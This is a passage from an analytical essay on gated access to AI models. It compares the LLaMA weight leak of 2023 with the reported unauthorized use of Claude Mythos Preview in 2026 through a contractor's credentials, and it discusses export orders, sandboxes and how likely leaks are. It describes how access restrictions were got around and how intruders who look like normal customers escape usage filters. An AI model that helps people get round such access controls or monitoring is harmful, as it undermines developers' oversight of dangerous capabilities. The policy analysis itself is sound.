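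Shevlane's first reply to the worry about power was that governments could set standards for access. In June 2026 a government intervened, but it moved the decision from a few companies to a few officials, under rules that users couldn't read. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the question of who may use these models as moving out of open politics. The intervention shows that outside control can leave users with no more say than before, though it doesn't refute Shevlane, who asked for clear standards and accountability.

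The episode also shows that a government can order a developer to withdraw any access the developer is able to withdraw. Commerce could cut off Fable's users because Anthropic had the only authorized copies and ran them for everyone else. An order to the developer of an open-weight model would leave every downloaded copy working. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Customers can therefore treat open weights as insurance against a cutoff. An article in War on the Rocks warned that every unpredictable cutoff could push companies and governments toward Chinese models, which are cheaper, nearly as capable and increasingly easy to deploy.

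## Access for approved users only: LLaMA in 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

A developer that wants neither a public release nor a closed model can approve users one by one. Meta did this in February 2023 for downloads of its language model LLaMA, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 for hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview. People without approval obtained LLaMA within a week and gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day, but only Meta permanently lost control of its model.

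### Meta's terms for LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said that few researchers could study large language models because training and running them took so much computing power. It said smaller models that performed well would let more people look for bias, false statements and other faults.

Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for LLaMA's weights. Meta released them under a noncommercial license for research, which it said would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It reviewed applications case by case and sent approved applicants a link to the files.

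Shevlane had already warned that people can pass on whatever a developer gives them, and Solaiman had called gated downloads technically unreliable for the same reason. Meta was relying on every approved person to keep the files private. The files were also valuable because, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA in tests matched or beat much larger models, including GPT-3, which outsiders could not download.

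### The leak

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the LLaMA files on the message board 4chan. The link led to a torrent, which lets downloaders fetch pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone also asked Meta to add the torrent to LLaMA's official code page.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described what happened next in an interview transcript he posted online as shawwn (2023), though this is only one participant's account. He started the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and grew impatient. Among the files he had already downloaded, he found the download link Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by mistake. The link still worked and was much faster, so Presser announced it publicly.

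Meta shut off the link within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a hosting service that didn't charge for downloads. More than 140,000 people saw his post about the new copy, and he assumed that thousands downloaded it.

Meta could close its own link because it ran the server, but it didn't control Presser's copy or the torrent. The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) later asked Meta for any takedown notices it had sent, though such notices could not have removed copies that people had stored.

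Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker because it had probably generated a separate link for each approved person. The risk of being identified might deter future leakers.

Meta defended its policy on 6 March, telling Reuters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Nellis reported that Meta would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers.

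### What people did with the weights

Within weeks, developers were adapting LLaMA. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca. A 2023 copy of Wikipedia's article on LLaMA, hosted on iiab.live, describes Alpaca as comparable to one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and cheap to train. Others built a chatbot called Vicuna, and by April another team had combined it with an image-recognition model to make LLaVA, which can answer questions about pictures. In *LLaVA*, Willison (2023) found the model's demo even more impressive than a similar model's.

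These projects can't all count as benefits of the leak, because academic groups could apply to Meta for the weights. Presser's own work is a clearer example of a benefit. Early users had complained that LLaMA wrote badly, and he traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's sample code, which did nothing to discourage repetition, for instance. He changed the settings and published the improved code, and the model then produced detailed and mostly accurate text about *Star Trek*. He also estimated that people could rent a chip able to run the largest version for about $2 an hour.

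The misuse documented in the first months was minor. The senators cited people who had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also noted that Stanford had taken Alpaca offline soon after launch, partly because it gave false and troubling answers. Their other examples concerned what LLaMA could do, such as writing a message in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to write.

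This is weak evidence of either safety or danger. Misuse could have gone unnoticed, because a swindler has no reason to report which model wrote a message and Meta had no logs to check. But Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers wouldn't bother with language models because they had much cheaper methods. Prakash had an interest in the matter, since his company was building open models.

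Presser, who welcomed the leak, expected the benefits, such as personal tutors for children, to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one, though he gave no basis for the ratio. Advocates of open research thought the leak would push developers to build better safeguards, according to *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023). Most of the biggest developers still kept their models closed.

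Jack Clark, who had helped announce GPT-2 and had since co-founded Anthropic, took the opposite view. He wrote that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to find a dangerous ability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had left LLaMA in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it. The license made this worse because it kept law-abiding companies from using the leaked weights in products but didn't stop criminals, who could ignore its terms.

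### The senators' question

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the subcommittee, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They said the leak had been predictable and that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop them from sharing the files.

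The senators' most useful question was whether Meta had considered an API or a "sandbox", a restricted environment on Meta's own computers where researchers could run the model. Either would have let Meta close a leaker's account. The senators also conceded the main argument against restricting access this way, that some research is harder without the full model. Presser could probably have fixed the settings in a good sandbox, but he would have needed access to it, and he wasn't on Meta's list of approved users.

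Critics saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not consider its release "an unacceptable risk", since the largest commercial models were more capable. He also doubted that the leak had changed much. By the time of the letter, an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better than LLaMA.

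If he was right, perfectly enforced access limits would have kept models of LLaMA's quality from the public for only about three months. Meta had also helped others catch up by describing its training data. Prakash's company used that description to build an open copy of the dataset.

Meta became more open after the leak. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial use, and in 2025 it released Llama 4, then its most advanced model, with open weights. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework, which doesn't commit the company to publishing one. The license terms have given Meta little control over how its models are used. They forbid military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used a Llama model.

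### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was more dangerous than LLaMA because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It found thousands of "zero-days", flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, and could write programs to exploit the flaws it found. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

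On 7 April 2026, Anthropic offered the model to a limited group so that defenders could find and fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants sent requests through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

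The group kept growing. By June, roughly 200 firms had access, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* (2026).

The head start was useful to Mozilla, which said on 21 April that it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

That same day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since 7 April. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of its systems. The group found the model by combining this access with information from an earlier data leak at another company. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

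The unauthorized users reportedly avoided cybersecurity work and used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, but this account comes from people with an obvious reason to play down what they did. Anthropic could at least compare it with its records, which Meta could never do with LLaMA. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that, according to Bloomberg's source, the users could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

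Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and that it had no evidence the problem had spread beyond that vendor. The group still had access two weeks after getting in, when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic does not appear to have announced when it cut the group off or what its investigation concluded.

Jake Williams criticized the delay in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He argued that if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic implied, "not having world class anomaly detection would be wildly irresponsible". He took the lapse as a sign that Anthropic was limiting access mainly because it lacked computing capacity. That doesn't follow, since a company can believe a model is dangerous and still guard it badly.

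The access restrictions also kept out people who had a good reason to use the model. *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (Tech Brew, 2026) pointed out that the forum had the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency did. In June, after the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its newer Mythos and Fable models from foreign nationals, the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access to Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept theirs.

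According to an unnamed source in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), a suspicion that a China-linked group had also gained access to Mythos was part of the reason for that order. The evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

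### The same weakness with different consequences

| | LLaMA | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What approved users received | The weights | Use of a hosted model |
| Time until outsiders got in | Seven days | Less than one day |
| Whose access they relied on | Probably an approved recipient's | A contractor's |
| How the public found out | Posts on 4chan and Twitter | A news report two weeks later |
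| What the developer could still stop | Downloads from its own server | All further use by the group |
| What it could not take back | Every copy of the model | Answers the group had already received |

In both cases the leak began with someone who had legitimate access. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use Mythos, and that a leak "was bound to happen".

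The arithmetic supports him. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2,500 people have access and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^2500, or about 92%. With only 100 people, it falls to about 10%. Any developer that adds users to a gated program increases this risk, and Anthropic roughly quadrupled its list of organizations in two months.

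A developer that lets only approved users download its model therefore depends on all of them to behave well and keep the model secure indefinitely. A developer that hosts its model can cut off a user who misbehaves, provided it notices. Meta reacted within hours of Presser's post, but that was too late. Anthropic could have ended the group's access on the first day, but apparently didn't know about it.

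Intruders may be hard to notice when they behave like ordinary customers. A filter for cyberattacks would not normally flag a request for a simple website. Anthropic would have had a better chance of noticing them by checking how accounts were used, such as whether a contractor's login was being used for the contractor's work. Even if a company revokes access quickly, intruders keep what they have already learned. If the group had asked Mythos for a way into some company's network, the group would still have had the answer after losing access to the model.

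### Downloads for credentialed researchers

*Beyond the Binary* proposes restricting access to some future models much as Meta did with LLaMA. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. The proposal draws on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which vet researchers and hold them to security standards. For broader, lower-risk work, the paper recommends sandboxes that don't give users access to the raw weights.

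Stricter vetting and better security would probably have helped Meta. A university could lose its access to future models if it leaked one, and separate links or hidden marks in each copy could help trace a leak. But a researcher's credentials are little indication of how well their laboratory protects its computers, and *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that people can get around current tracing and watermarking techniques.

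The proposal also assigns the two methods the wrong way round. It would give vetted researchers the weights of the riskiest models and put safer experiments in the sandbox. LLaMA's leak suggests that the riskiest models should stay in the sandbox, even when every user is an approved expert, because a leak can't be undone. Gated downloads make more sense for a model, such as Stable Diffusion, that the developer could tolerate everyone having, because a leak then only makes the public release happen earlier.

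Some research needs the weights themselves. Shevlane proposed that the developer run researchers' code and return the results. The developer could still refuse research it dislikes, but the security of the weights would not depend on every recipient being careful.

### How much time a gate buys

Access restrictions work only for a limited time, even if nobody gets around them, because other developers eventually publish models that are just as capable. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In 2024, it had estimated a gap of 5 to 22 months across a range of tasks.

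Six to seven months after 7 April 2026 is early October to early November. If the estimate held for Mythos Preview, people could by then download a model with similar cyber abilities and run it without Anthropic's knowledge. The lag is an average, so a particular model may keep its lead for longer or lose it sooner.

A head start of half a year helps defenders if they use it. Mozilla could repair its 271 flaws in that time, though each repair protects only people who install it. The forum's two weeks of access did little to shorten defenders' head start over everyone else, because its members could share a login but not the model. If the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked as quickly as LLaMA's, anyone with suitable hardware could have been running it by 14 April.
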